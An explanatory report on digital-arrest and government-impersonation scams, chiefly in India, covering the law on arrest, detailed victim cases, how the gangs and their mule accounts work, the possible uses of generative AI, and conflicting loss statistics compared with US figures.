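# Impersonated authority: digital-arrest scams, government-impersonation fraud and what generative AI adds to them

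## What does it mean to treat impersonated authority as a threat?

A digital arrest is a fraud in which callers posing as police officers, investigators or judges tell victims they are under arrest by video call, keep them under watch and demand money. The name comes from India, which also has the best-documented cases. Digital arrest is one form of authority-impersonation fraud, meaning any fraud that relies mainly on a false claim to be a public official or public body. Similar frauds occur in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and elsewhere.

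The case that took the matter to India's highest court began in Ambala, in the northern state of Haryana. In September 2025, callers claiming to be from the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI, the national investigating agency), the Enforcement Directorate (ED, which pursues money laundering) and the judiciary contacted a retired couple there. They showed the couple forged Supreme Court orders and threatened them with arrest and the seizure of their property. The couple transferred ₹1.055 crore in about two weeks. They then wrote to the Supreme Court of India, which opened a case on its own initiative, *In Re* (2025).

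A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million. The $335 million in the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Apex Court Hands CBI Nationwide Probe of $335 Million Digital Arrest Scams* and the roughly ₹3,000 crore then before the Court imply a rate of about ₹90 to the dollar in December 2025. At that rate, a lakh is about $1,100, a crore is about $111,000, and the Ambala couple lost about $117,000.

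### Arrest in Indian law

Indian law does not provide for arrest by telephone or video call. Under Section 43 of the code of criminal procedure, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), whoever makes an arrest must "actually touch or confine the body" of the person, unless that person submits to custody "by word or action" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 43 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023*, 2023). The code normally presumes that a woman has submitted once an officer tells her of the arrest.

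Submitting by word replaces only the touch. An arrest still requires an officer and a custody to submit to, so a frightened person who submits to a stranger on a video call has not been arrested. Roy's *No WhatsApp notices* reports that in July 2025 the Supreme Court held that police must physically serve notices calling suspects in for questioning, and not send them through WhatsApp, because the manner of service affects a person's liberty. Arrest is a more serious step than a notice, so police can hardly carry one out over WhatsApp.

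"There is no system like digital arrest in the law," Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in a radio address in October 2024, according to Telangana Today's *Mann Ki Baat* (2024). That month the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), the Home Ministry's cybercrime unit, advised the public that police, the CBI, customs, the ED and judges do not arrest people on video calls, The Tribune reported. A demand for money is another sign of a scam. Kerala Police's *Digital Arrest* tells residents that no officer will ask for payment during an investigation.

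The fraudsters themselves use the phrase "digital arrest". In March 2025, less than five months after the Prime Minister's broadcast, a caller told a woman that she was under "digital arrest" over a money-laundering case and sent her a supposed Supreme Court order on WhatsApp, according to the prosecution in a bail matter before the Delhi High Court (2026).

### Greed, affection and fear

Most frauds that take large sums from individuals exploit greed, affection or fear. Investment frauds exploit greed. The ED, as reported by The Tribune, described scammers who used fake advertisements and invented success stories to build credibility until people invested significant amounts. In romance frauds, which exploit affection, the fraudster courts the victim and then claims to need money. Authority-impersonation fraud exploits fear of the state.

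Targets of investment scams expect a profit, and targets of romance scams expect to help someone. The target of a digital arrest expects, at best, to return to his situation before the call. The usual advice to distrust whatever sounds too good to be true doesn't help him, because he has no offer to turn down.

Real cases mix the levers. Some victims in the ED's account of investment fraud also faced a fake arrest by customs and the CBI, and then paid again to "regularise" their funds. A Home Ministry alert of May 2024, carried by Greater Kashmir, described callers who use both affection and fear by claiming to hold a victim's relative over a crime or an accident. Sorting cases by main lever therefore takes judgement, and official definitions differ. The lawyer assisting the Supreme Court sorted the complaints into digital arrest, investment and part-time-job scams. In the Court's December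 2025 order in *In Re* (2025), she defined digital arrest by the victim's belief that money is owed to a government authority, followed by "coercive acts of extortion". The definition in The Tribune's report of the I4C advisory instead requires confinement in front of a phone camera, so a caller who demands back taxes and never asks for video would fit only the lawyer's definition. These differences affect case counts. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) gives figures from the National Cybercrime Reporting Portal, where Indians file complaints online, that combine digital arrests with "related cyber crimes".

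### Deception and coercion

Deception gets people to act by giving them a false belief, while coercion does so by threatening them with arrest, seizure or disgrace. An investment fraud can work by deception alone. A digital-arrest scam needs both, because victims pay when they fear the threat, and they fear it because they believe the lie about who is calling.

Indian criminal law treats extortion and cheating as separate offences. Section 308 of the penal code, as given in the Government of West Bengal's annotated edition, *The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*, defines extortion as intentionally putting a person in fear of injury and thereby dishonestly inducing that person to hand over property. Section 318 covers cheating. The law-training company LawSikho explains that fear has the same role in extortion as deception has in cheating. The Ambala police registered the couple's complaints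 under both sections, and also under Section 127, which covers wrongful confinement, although nobody had touched the couple or locked a door.

An impersonator's threat of arrest can amount to extortion even though he has no power to arrest anyone. Extortion depends on whether fear produced the payment, and the wording of Section 308 does not require that the offender be able to carry out the threat. One of the section's illustrations is a threat sent as an electronic message. Unlike an armed robber, however, the impersonator relies entirely on deception, and his power ends when the victim stops believing him. A reliable way to check an official's identity would therefore be very valuable.

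Threats can also frighten people who do not fully believe the caller. *The Digital Arrest Scam That Made India's Supreme Court Take Note* (Jain, 2025) reports an interview with a woman from Gurgaon, near Delhi, who thought the first call was a scam but stayed on the line to see where it would lead. She spent eight days under watch and lost her savings. This is one person's memory two years later, but it fits a pattern in which threats wear down a doubt that was correct. The security researcher Srinivas Kodali suggested to Jain that some people may take the caller for a real policeman who wants a bribe. Such victims are wrong about who is calling but know the demand is unlawful, and they pay because they are afraid.

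Judges have used stronger words than extortion for digital arrest. *Digital arrest scamsters must be dealt with ruthlessly* (Roy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chief Justice, Surya Kant, called extortion "the simplest offence" and digital arrest "digital dacoity". Dacoity in Indian law is robbery by a gang of five or more. The term fits badly as a legal category, because the penal code treats extortion as robbery only when the offender is present and threatens instant harm, and these offenders are often in another country. But it comes closer than "cheating" to describing what victims go through.

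### Attackers, targets and the limiting step

Treating impersonated authority as a threat, in the sense security specialists use, means building a threat model, which is a structured account of who attacks whom, by what steps and with what resources, and which step limits the attack. The steps, from the first call to the last transfer, need a separate, full account.

The attackers are organised groups. The Home Ministry's 2024 alert attributed the frauds to cross-border syndicates, and the Supreme Court found that they often operate from outside India, so it told the CBI to seek Interpol's help. Part of the business runs from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where many workers carry out frauds, some of them as victims of trafficking. Other parts have to be local, and the December order gave the CBI a free hand to investigate bankers who help open accounts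 for the fraudsters.

Several Indian states told the Court that senior citizens are the most frequent targets. Those reports come from police files and do not measure risk by age. Victims also include working professionals and at least one industrialist, who lost ₹7 crore according to Moneylife Foundation's *Fraud Alert*.

To reach and rob them, the attackers need four things:

- **Contact data.** Rupesh Mittal, who runs a cyber-awareness foundation, told Jain that fraudsters draw on leaked customer records, and he named breaches at a pizza chain and an online grocer. The Ambala couple's call came soon after they had visited their bank about a misdirected transfer. That may point to a leak closer to home, though nobody has shown one.
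- **Callers.** Somebody has to speak the victim's language, play several officials and keep watch, sometimes for days.
- **A credible identity.** Uniforms, forged court papers and rooms fitted out as police stations all serve here. So does spoofing, which means making a call or message show a false number or sender name. The Home Ministry told Parliament in 2025 of calls from abroad that appear on the victim's phone as Indian mobile numbers.
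- **A way to receive money.** Stolen funds go first to mule accounts, bank accounts that are often rented or opened in another person's name and that pass the money on. Singh, in *Digital Arrest*, written for the government think-tank NITI Aayog, describes the money moving in small amounts through several accounts and then offshore.

Mule accounts make it hard to tell attackers from victims. The Chief Justice made the remark about dacoity at a hearing where two of the accused said criminals had used their company's account without their knowledge. The judges were unmoved, and one called the petitioner a "foot soldier in the crime".

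A limiting step is the one whose capacity sets the output of the whole process. In an invented example, a gang has enough callers to hold 20,000 conversations a month, and one in a thousand ends with a person willing to pay. That makes 20 people, but the gang's mule accounts can take in money from only ten before banks block them, so it robs ten people a month. Doubling its callers would frighten 40 people into trying to pay but the gang would still rob ten, while doubling its accounts would let it rob 20. A defender who wants to cut losses should therefore target the accounts, and a new technology that makes calls cheaper is no cause for worry until accounts become easier to get.

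The real figures are mostly unknown, but the Ambala case allows a rough estimate. Keeping one person on watch around the clock for two weeks takes 336 hours, so the ₹1.055 crore the couple lost works out to about ₹31,000 ($350) an hour. Even with a few people on each shift, guarding a victim who pays costs little compared with what it brings in. If labour limits the fraud at all, the limit is more likely the time spent on the many calls that lead nowhere. The estimate rests on one very large success, so it doesn't show what the average call brings in.

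The Supreme Court has acted as though several steps matter. Its February 2026 order in *In Re* (2026) covered software that detects mule accounts, rules on SIM cards and spoofed calls, and debit holds, which temporarily block money from leaving an account while someone checks a suspect payment. In November 2026, according to Anjum (2026), the Court directed WhatsApp and other messaging services to tell it how they propose to prevent digital arrests. In these orders, the Court did not rank the steps or estimate which one most limits the fraud.

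In this threat model, generative AI, meaning models that produce text, speech, images or video on request, makes some of these resources easier to obtain. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists uses including translation that hides a foreign fraudster's mistakes, fake law-enforcement credentials, live video chats with supposed police officers, and voice clones, which are synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. A voice clone is clearly useful when the caller claims to be holding a relative, but less so when the "officer" is a stranger whose voice the victim has never heard. Almost all of these uses help with supplying callers or making an identity credible. They hardly help with receiving money, except when criminals use cloned voices to get into other people's bank accounts. The alert lists possible uses without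 counts, so it doesn't show how often any of them happens.

Three questions follow from the model. The first is what share of people obey a false official, and what about the call makes them obey. The second is whether AI widens the fraud's reach, which depends on whether it eases the step that now limits the fraud or only lowers the cost of something the gangs already had plenty of. The third is which measures reduce losses, as distinct from raising awareness, freezing accounts or producing arrests.

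## How does a digital arrest unfold, and what can a victim be made to do?

In July 2025 the Additional District and Sessions Court, Kalyani (2025), in West Bengal, convicted nine people over a digital arrest and sentenced them all to life imprisonment. The victim, a retired agricultural scientist, lost nearly ₹1 crore, according to The Week's *Bengal court sentences nine to life imprisonment in cyber fraud case* (2025). Jain described the verdict as perhaps one of the first convictions of its kind in India.

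Few digital-arrest cases have been tried, so most of what is known about them comes from victims' complaints, press interviews and investigators' statements. These accounts agree closely on the order of events, which is some reason to believe them, though the details of any one case are usually still allegations.

### From the first call to the last transfer

The caller begins with an accusation about something in the target's name, such as a parcel, a phone number or a bank account. Shweta Arya, the Gurgaon woman who stayed on the line to see where the call would lead, told Jain that a "customs" official had accused her of human trafficking and said officers had found 16 passports and 58 debit cards in her parcel. A supposed telecom official told a 74-year-old retired medical officer that someone had misused her Aadhaar number, India's national identity number, according to NDTV's *India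 Lost Rs 54,000 Crore To 'Digital Arrest' Scams. What Must Change*. In the Kalyani case, Firstpost reported, a man called the scientist on 19 October 2024 and gave his name, his rank and a police station in Mumbai.

People know whether they posted a parcel, but they can't tell from home whether a stranger has used their identity to post one. The caller can therefore accept an honest denial and carry on with the scam.

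Next, a more senior officer takes over. The Week's *Elderly couple duped of Rs 30 lakh in cyber fraud* (2025) reports a complaint by a woman in Faridabad, near Delhi. On 16 June 2025 a man claiming to be an inspector from the Mumbai Crime Branch rang her, told her she had been arrested and hung up. Someone in police uniform then video-called from another number and told her she was under house arrest in a money-laundering case. In the medical officer's case, the supposed telecom official gave way to a man posing as a senior policeman, who said ₹6 crore had passed through an account in her name. People who doubt a caller would normally seek a second opinion, but the scammers supply one themselves by having a supposedly higher-ranking official call from another number and back up the first.

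Forged papers soon follow, often on the same day and usually over WhatsApp. Most people have never seen a genuine arrest warrant, so they have nothing to compare a forged one with. Looking the document up online may not help either. In June 2026 the CBI said it had found a website whose address closely resembled the Supreme Court's, according to IANS's *CBI raids over 80 locations in 16 states in digital arrest scam*. The fraudsters had been uploading fake court orders and police documents to it.

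The callers then order the victim to stay on camera and tell nobody. The Tribune reported on a couple who stayed in their home for about two days while the callers repeatedly rang on video to keep them from contacting anyone else. Whenever the husband went to the bank to make a transfer, the criminals, posing as police, kept talking to him on a video call, even while a clerk served him. A bank clerk is often the last outsider who could ask what a payment is for. Arya said she had lost control of her phone, so the fraudsters could approve large transactions when her bank's automated system rang to confirm them.

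Callers present the transfer of money as part of the investigation, telling the victim to move savings into an official account where officers will verify them. Because victims expect the money back, they probably find it easier to pay without asking for advice. This expectation also makes repeated demands easier, since cooperating looks like the way to recover money already sent. The Faridabad couple broke a fixed deposit and lost ₹30 lakh in three days. The medical officer lost nearly ₹4.2 crore.

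Some victims stay under control far longer. IANS's *Digital arrest crackdown* (2026) reports three such cases, which the CBI described in September 2026. A victim in Karnataka spent a month under digital arrest and lost ₹15.45 crore. Over three months, a victim in Gujarat lost ₹19.24 crore and one connected with BITS Pilani, a university, lost ₹7.67 crore. Nobody could stay awake on camera for three months, so the callers must have relied on the victims to follow the rules when no one was watching.

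The fraud ends when an outsider gets through, the savings run out or the scammers stop calling. A friend reached Arya on the eighth day and told her how to disconnect. She went straight to the police, who at first refused to register a complaint, and it took her 20 days to get one on file. Victims also tend to have little evidence. Mimansa Ambastha, a lawyer who has represented several of them, told NDTV that callers often force people to delete any recording of the video calls.

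### The Ambala couple, 3 to 16 September 2025

Shashi and Harish Sachdeva, the retired couple whose letter reached the Supreme Court, had visited their bank because ₹15,000 meant for their son-in-law had gone to a man with a similar name. Shortly afterwards, a caller told them that someone was misusing their Aadhaar card and that they were key suspects in a ₹1,100 crore money-laundering case. Whatever explains the timing, people who have just had a payment go astray have more reason to believe that something is wrong with their accounts.

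The forged papers came at once. The Supreme Court of India's order of 17 October 2025 listed a "Freeze Order" under the money-laundering statute, with a reference number, and an "Arrest Order" bearing the stamps of an ED officer in Mumbai and a court. Both were dated 3 September, the day the fraud began. The fraudsters also forged judges' signatures on a "Surveillance Order" and invented proceedings before the Bombay High Court. Together the papers gave the couple official-looking reasons why their savings were at risk, why they faced jail and why a stranger was entitled to watch them.

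Jain also mentions a forged order in the name of Sanjiv Khanna, a real Supreme Court judge who had retired as Chief Justice in May 2025, nearly four months before the call. A lawyer would probably have noticed this, but the couple could not show the order to one without breaking the rule of secrecy.

The callers watched the couple over Skype. "We had to take permission for every little thing," Harish Sachdeva told Jain, including going to the bathroom. He still went out to buy milk, spoke to a rickshaw driver, and attended a prayer service at a neighbour's house for a friend who had died that week, while the callers timed his absence to the second. They seemed to know whom he had met, and they threatened the couple's granddaughter. Nobody has established how they followed his movements, though a phone left on in his pocket would have been enough. His neighbours could have told him it was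 a scam, but he believed that asking them would lead the police to act against his family.

The ₹1.055 crore they sent included money from gold they had sold. They believe the fraudsters decided there was nothing left to take and then sent a message to their daughter. On 16 September they switched off the phone with her help. They went to the police and on 21 September wrote to the Supreme Court.

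The Court took up the complaint on 17 October. It recorded the calls, the threats and the payments as things the couple "have alleged", but treated the forgery of court orders as a fact. It said it was "aghast" and gave the forgery as its reason for not leaving the case to the state police.

### S. P. Oswal and the staged hearing

S. P. Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of the textile company Vardhman, lost ₹7 crore (about $780,000) in two days in August 2024, even though he had lawyers, managers and decades of experience with officials. His account in NDTV's *A Call, Digital Arrest, Rs 7 Crore Transferred* (2024) is the fullest description by a victim of how the persuasion worked. He dates the first call to 28 September, which must be a mistake, because the same article dates the digital arrest to 28 and 29 August and his police complaint to 31 August.

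A voice threatened to disconnect Oswal's phone, and then a man said he was calling from a CBI office in Mumbai. He said that Oswal's name was on a phone number he had not taken out and on a bank account with irregular transactions. When Oswal said he had no such account, the caller replied that someone had opened it with his Aadhaar details and that it was linked to the case against Naresh Goyal, the former chairman of Jet Airways. The case was real and easy to look up, since Goyal's arrest in 2023 had been national news. The Faridabad woman's callers also cited Jet Airways ten months later.

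Oswal himself then suggested an explanation, telling the callers that he had flown with Jet Airways and might have given the airline his identity details. The officer agreed that someone might have misused his documents and promised to protect him if he cooperated. "That gave me some confidence," Oswal said. The man threatening him was now also offering to clear him, so resisting would have meant losing that protection.

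Much of what followed looked like routine paperwork. A "chief investigating officer" sent Oswal about 70 surveillance rules and told him to write a letter requesting a priority investigation. The callers took a statement covering his childhood, education, business career and property. A genuine investigator might ask about all of this, but the gang also learned from his answers how much he owned.

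They forbade him to speak about the case, saying that under a "National Secrets Act" he and anyone he told could go to jail for three to five years. India has no law of that name, although it does have an Official Secrets Act. As far as he knew, asking a colleague for advice could have sent the colleague to prison too.

Oswal then attended a fake hearing on the video call, where he saw a courtroom and a man posing as D. Y. Chandrachud, Chief Justice of India at the time, who heard his case and issued an order. Oswal received the order over WhatsApp and moved ₹7 crore into several accounts. A police official in Punjab told Reuters that a fraud involving a fake Supreme Court session was unheard of, Deccan Herald reported.

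The fake documents shown to Paul Oswal had errors that a specialist would have caught. The arrest warrant combined the emblem of the Enforcement Directorate (ED) with a Mumbai Police stamp, which a genuine ED warrant does not carry. The court order named the case "Justice Dhananjaya Y Chandrachud vs Shri Paul Oswal", which made the judge a party to the case he was hearing. But the order had a bar code and a digital signature, as real Supreme Court orders do, and Oswal was looking at it alone. He said he was "overwhelmed by the intimidation and assurance".

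Oswal complained quickly. The police registered a case on 31 August and, with I4C's help, froze three accounts. He recovered ₹5.25 crore from them, three-quarters of his loss. The police called it the largest recovery in any such case in India.

### The people behind the calls

Investigators mostly find the people who handle the money rather than those who pose as officials. In one case the CBI identified 238 victims, 67 first-layer bank accounts and transactions of about ₹80 crore, and searched 93 places in 16 states, according to a government status report to the Supreme Court summarised in SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call "Kill Switch"* (2026). This appears to be the investigation that began with the false Supreme Court website, which the CBI said in June covered more than 200 frauds and 16 states.

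A first-layer account is the mule account that the victim pays into. Gangs open some of these accounts in the names of dormant entities, according to an Enforcement Directorate (2026) press release about a senior citizen who lost ₹2.60 crore.

The ₹80 crore averages about ₹34 lakh for each of the 238 victims, or roughly $37,000. The typical victim probably lost less. If one of the 238 had lost as much as the victim in Gujarat, the others would average under ₹26 lakh. The total also counts transactions, which may not match losses exactly.

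The number of victims per account offers some evidence about which step limits the fraud. The gang used 67 accounts to rob 238 people, so each account took in about ₹1.2 crore from three or four victims on average. Some accounts must therefore have stayed open after the first theft. If banks had closed every account after one victim, the gang would have needed more than three times as many accounts to rob the same number of people.

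The ED's account of the Oswal case shows how the gang divided the work. According to IANS's *Rs 7 crore digital arrest* (2026), the money first reached the accounts of two companies. One of them sent it on to mule accounts in sums of ₹2 to 5 lakh, and people immediately withdrew it in cash. Moving a single crore in such sums takes 20 to 50 transfers, which explains why the gang needed so many accounts. The ED counted more than 200, NDTV's *Probe Agency ED Arrests Key Accused In Rs 7-Crore "Digital Arrest" Scam* reported, and the police had by then linked nine other complaints to the same group.

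The ED described several distinct jobs:

- **Handlers** recruited account holders and took a commission in cryptocurrency and cash. One worked on the instructions of an associate in Nepal, and another supplied accounts to people in Cambodia and Vietnam.
- **Account holders** were often poor people who had expected a loan or a job. Others knew that they were renting out an account but not, by their own telling, what for. One of the first two men arrested, a small trader from Guwahati, told the police that the gang had described the money as gaming prizes. He had agreed to receive ₹2 crore and received ₹9.2 crore, which is more than Oswal's whole loss, so other money must have passed through too.
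- **Launderers** moved funds through shell companies and sent them abroad disguised as payments for trade.

Some bank staff may also be involved. In August 2026 the CBI charged a deputy manager at Axis Bank with taking a share of ₹1.6 crore stolen from a woman in Delhi, according to IANS's *CBI charge sheets bank officer, firm owner* (2026). The CBI attributed the fraud to a network operating from Southeast Asia.

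The courts have yet to rule on any of these charges. The charges also give a lopsided picture, because police can trace a bank account to a name and address more easily than they can trace a caller on a foreign connection, so they reach the account holders first. In October 2025 the CBI traced about 40 people from the complaints of nine victims by following accounts and phone connections, as The News Minute's *Operation Chakra-V* reported. The people who played the policeman and the judge rarely appear in the published cases. The charge sheets, as reported, do not name the person who posed as the Chief Justice and ordered Oswal to pay.

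### Acts other than payment

Arya told Jain that at the height of her fear she "would've probably committed murder if they had asked me to". Callers posing as officials have got people to do things very different from handing over money, and some of these acts have harmed others.

Callers can make victims stage their own kidnappings. In July 2020 the police in New South Wales, Australia, said they had confirmed eight "virtual kidnappings" of Chinese students that year, with ransoms totalling A$3.2 million. The callers typically claimed to be from a Chinese embassy, consulate or police force and told the student he or she was implicated in a crime in China. When the student could pay no more, the callers ordered the student to cut off contact with family, rent a hotel room and pose for photographs or video as a bound hostage. The callers then sent the images to the parents with a ransom demand.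 One father had paid more than A$2 million when he received a video of his daughter tied up. He contacted the police in Sydney, who found her safe.

The scammers use the student's obedience to deceive the parents. Parents who ring their child to check get no answer, because the child has been ordered not to pick up, and the silence seems to confirm the kidnapping. In December 2023 police in Riverdale, Utah, searched for a 17-year-old Chinese exchange student whose parents had paid about $80,000 after receiving a picture of him apparently held captive. Officers found him alone in a tent in the mountains, cold and frightened. They said the callers had persuaded him that his family was in danger, so the callers controlled him through a threat to his relatives and may not have posed as officials. These accounts come from the police, and most of the callers have not been caught or brought to court.

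In Russia, callers have apparently persuaded people, many of them pensioners, to commit arson. Waves of attacks hit military enlistment offices in the summer of 2023 and bank branches, cash machines, post offices and police vehicles in December 2024, and some of the attackers said afterwards that they had acted on telephone instructions. In the usual account, the callers posed as bank security staff or officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. They first took the person's savings, then described the attack as part of an operation to catch the fraudsters or as the way to get the money back.

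The attacks certainly happened, and Russian courts have convicted some of the people who carried them out, in some cases of terrorism. These convictions establish at most who carried out the attacks, and it is less certain who made the calls. Russian authorities blame Ukrainian intelligence services and call centres in Ukraine, but Russia is at war with Ukraine, so this is one side's claim. Ukraine's security service similarly accuses Russian agents of recruiting Ukrainians, including teenagers, for arson and bombings.

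The defendants' accounts also call for some caution, because someone facing a long sentence has a reason to say that a caller made him do it, and a state that does not want to admit to domestic protest has a reason to agree. But many of the accused were elderly, had no record of political activity and had just lost their savings, which fits the pattern of authority-impersonation fraud elsewhere better than it fits politically motivated sabotage.

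The best-documented case of this sort is American, and no money was at stake. On 9 April 2004 a man calling himself "Officer Scott" phoned a McDonald's restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and told an assistant manager, Donna Summers, that an employee had stolen from a customer. He said he had Summers's manager on another line. On his instructions, Summers took the employee, 18-year-old Louise Ogborn, into an office, searched her and took away her clothes. Ogborn remained there for more than three hours. When Summers had to go back to work, the caller told her to find someone else to guard Ogborn. She called in her fiancé, Walter Nix, who sexually assaulted Ogborn while following the caller's orders.

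The hoax ended when a maintenance worker, asked to take over, refused. Summers then phoned her manager and learned that the manager had been at home and had never spoken to the caller. Summers could have made that call at any time, but she hadn't because the caller had told her that the manager was already on the line.

Courts have tested this case more thoroughly than any of the others. Nix pleaded guilty to sexual abuse and other offences and received a five-year sentence. Summers entered an Alford plea to unlawful imprisonment, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received probation. In 2007 a jury awarded Ogborn about $6.1 million against McDonald's, which had known of earlier hoax calls to its restaurants. The Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld her award in *McDonald's Corp. v. Ogborn* (2009). No court has established who made the call. Prosecutors charged David Stewart, a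 prison guard from Florida, but a jury acquitted him in 2006.

### Deaths

Some victims have died by suicide. In January 2020 a 28-year-old job-seeker in South Korea spent about 11 hours on the phone with a man posing as a prosecutor in Seoul and handed over 4.2 million won, about $3,600. He died within days, leaving a note saying he was innocent. The sum was small compared with the Indian losses, and the note suggests he feared prosecution more than he regretted losing the money. He seems never to have learned that there was no case against him. Police later arrested members of the gang.

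In March 2025 an elderly couple in Belagavi district, in the Indian state of Karnataka, died after losing more than ₹50 lakh to callers who had threatened them over the supposed misuse of a phone number. Police relied on a note there too. Such notes show what was on a person's mind, but not whether the fraud was the only cause. There is no official count of deaths linked to digital arrest, so the number of other such deaths is unknown.

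## How many people lose money this way, in India and elsewhere?

Between 1 January and 31 August 2026, Indians filed 21,928 complaints of digital arrest on the national portal and reported losing more than ₹647 crore, about $72 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026). In 2024, the peak year, they filed 123,672 complaints. Most other countries count all impersonation of officials together, and some of their totals are much larger. People in the United States reported losing about $920 million to government impersonators in 2025.

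All these figures count reports, so they leave out people who paid and told nobody, and may include people who lost nothing but filed a complaint.

### Complaints and losses in India

In March 2025 the Ministry of Home Affairs gave Parliament the portal's totals for 2022 to 2024. SCC Online reports the newer complaint counts that the government gave the Supreme Court in August 2026. Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026) covers a later status report, which included the money lost. The averages in the table are losses divided by complaints.

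| Period | Complaints | Reported loss | Average per complaint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | ₹91 crore | ₹23,000 | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| 2023 | 60,676 | ₹339 crore | ₹56,000 | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| 2024 | 123,672 | ₹1,936 crore | ₹1.57 lakh | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| 2025 | 58,239 | figures conflict | – | SCC Online |
| January to June 2026 | 16,377 | – | – | SCC Online |
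| January to August 2026 | 21,928 | over ₹647 crore | ₹2.95 lakh | Hindustan Times |

If complaints continue at the rate of the first eight months, 2026 will end with about 33,000, roughly a quarter of the 2024 number. Losses have fallen less and are running at about ₹970 crore a year, half the 2024 total. The average reported loss has therefore nearly doubled since 2024, from about $1,700 to about $3,300.

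Most of the fall in complaints came in 2025. The portal received about 340 complaints a day in 2024 and 300 a day in January and February 2025, then about 130 a day over the rest of that year. The rate was 90 a day in the first half of 2026 and again in July and August, so the decline may have stopped. The figures for the latest months could still rise, because victims whom scammers control for weeks complain late. A Home Ministry official credits awareness campaigns for the drop, though the authorities were also blocking SIM cards and messaging accounts in the same period.

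The average loss per complaint may have risen without gangs taking more from each victim. In an invented example, 100 people complain in one year, of whom 20 lost ₹7.5 lakh each and 80 lost nothing, so the average is ₹1.5 lakh. Two years later, 25 people complain, of whom ten lost ₹7.5 lakh each and 15 lost nothing, so the average is ₹3 lakh. The average doubles because a smaller share of the complaints are about failed calls, which could easily happen once a scam is so well known that people hang up and forget about it. The published totals do not separate complaints with a loss from those without one, so we can't tell from them whether this happened in India.

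Averages also overstate what a typical victim loses, because a few very large thefts pull them up. One victim in Gujarat lost ₹19.24 crore, as much as 650 average complainants of 2026 combined. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) reports that victims lost S$913.1 million to scams of all kinds in 2025. Divided among the 41,974 scam and cybercrime cases that year, this is about S$21,800 a case, but the median loss was S$1,644. Only about one case in twenty involved S$100,000 or more.

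### Three different totals for 2025

India's loss figures for 2025 disagree so much that they point to different trends.

ThePrint's *MHA data shows digital arrest scams are on a decline in India* (2026) cites I4C figures of 17,264 cases and ₹644 crore. The case count cannot cover the same category as the earlier totals, because the Ministry had already told Parliament of 17,718 incidents in January and February 2025 alone. ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* (2026) puts digital arrest at 6% of 28.15 lakh cyber fraud cases and 9% of ₹22,495 crore in losses, or about 169,000 cases and ₹2,025 crore. IANS, also using I4C data, reports lower total cyber fraud losses of ₹19,813 crore and a digital-arrest share of 8%, or about ₹1,585 crore.

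| Basis for 2025 | Cases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| I4C figures in ThePrint | 17,264 | ₹644 crore |
| Share of all cyber fraud in ThePrint | about 169,000 | about ₹2,025 crore |
| Share of all cyber fraud in IANS | – | about ₹1,585 crore |
| Count given to the Supreme Court, in SCC Online | 58,239 | – |

The case counts differ tenfold, which is too much for rounding or late complaints to explain. Some of the officials who compiled them probably defined "digital arrest" more broadly than others.

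If the 2025 total was ₹644 crore, losses fell by two-thirds that year and have since risen by about half, to the current rate of ₹970 crore a year. If it was ₹2,025 crore, losses rose slightly in 2025 and then halved. SCC Online reports that the Supreme Court found in August 2026 that the amounts lost had "decreased substantially", but its report does not include the amounts. Comparing 2024 with 2026 is safer, because the official totals for those periods at least come from the same portal and differ by enough that some error would not erase the gap.

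### The ₹3,000 crore and ₹54,000 crore figures

Two much larger numbers circulate in Indian coverage, and people often misread both.

The first figure comes from a Supreme Court of India hearing on 3 November 2025. After reading sealed reports from the Home Ministry and the CBI, the judges expressed shock that fraudsters had taken more than ₹3,000 crore from victims, according to The Pioneer's *SC raises alarm on digital arrests frauds* (2025). This is a running total. The court's order from that day gives no sum and records only that the judges opened the CBI's report, read it and sealed it again. The figure appears to be the sum of the Ministry's totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024, which add up to ₹2,366 crore, and ThePrint's ₹644 crore for 2025, making ₹3,010 crore. With either of the higher estimates for 2025, the running total by November would probably have been nearer ₹3,700 or ₹4,000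 crore. This is an inference, since the reports remain sealed.

The second number, ₹54,000 crore, covers every kind of cyber fraud in India between April 2021 and November 2025, as Kerala Kaumudi's *Digital fraud of Rs 54,000 crore* (2026) shows. It became associated with the digital-arrest case around the hearing of 9 February 2026, though the Supreme Court of India's order of that date does not contain it. Kerala Kaumudi's *India reports 31 lakh complaints against spam calls and digital arrest scams* and an NDTV headline both attribute the whole sum to digital arrests. Official digital-arrest losses since 2022 come to about ₹4,400 crore, even with the highest estimate for 2025, so this misreading inflates them at least twelvefold.

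*Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years* (Sharma, 2026) gives a third total and applies the 8% share that IANS gave for 2025 to all six years. But digital arrest made up a much smaller share of the money in the early years, when the Ministry recorded digital-arrest losses of ₹91 crore and ₹339 crore. The six-year total is also smaller than the ₹54,000 crore that covers less than five years, so the two cannot come from the same count.

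### The United States

The US has two main counts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, received reports of about $920 million lost to government impersonators in 2025, up from $789 million in 2024. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded 32,424 complaints of government impersonation in 2025, with losses of $798 million, up from 17,367 complaints and $406 million in 2024.

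From 2024 to 2025, the FTC's total rose by 17% and IC3's nearly doubled. The FTC's total was almost twice IC3's in 2024 but only 15% larger in 2025.

Part of the explanation is that victims choose where to report. Some tell the FTC, the FBI or both, and many tell neither. The FTC also adds reports from state agencies and organisations such as the Better Business Bureau to its own, while IC3 relies on complaints filed through its website. If more victims learned about IC3 in 2025, its count would rise even if fraud did not increase. The two totals overlap by an unknown amount, so adding them would count some thefts twice.

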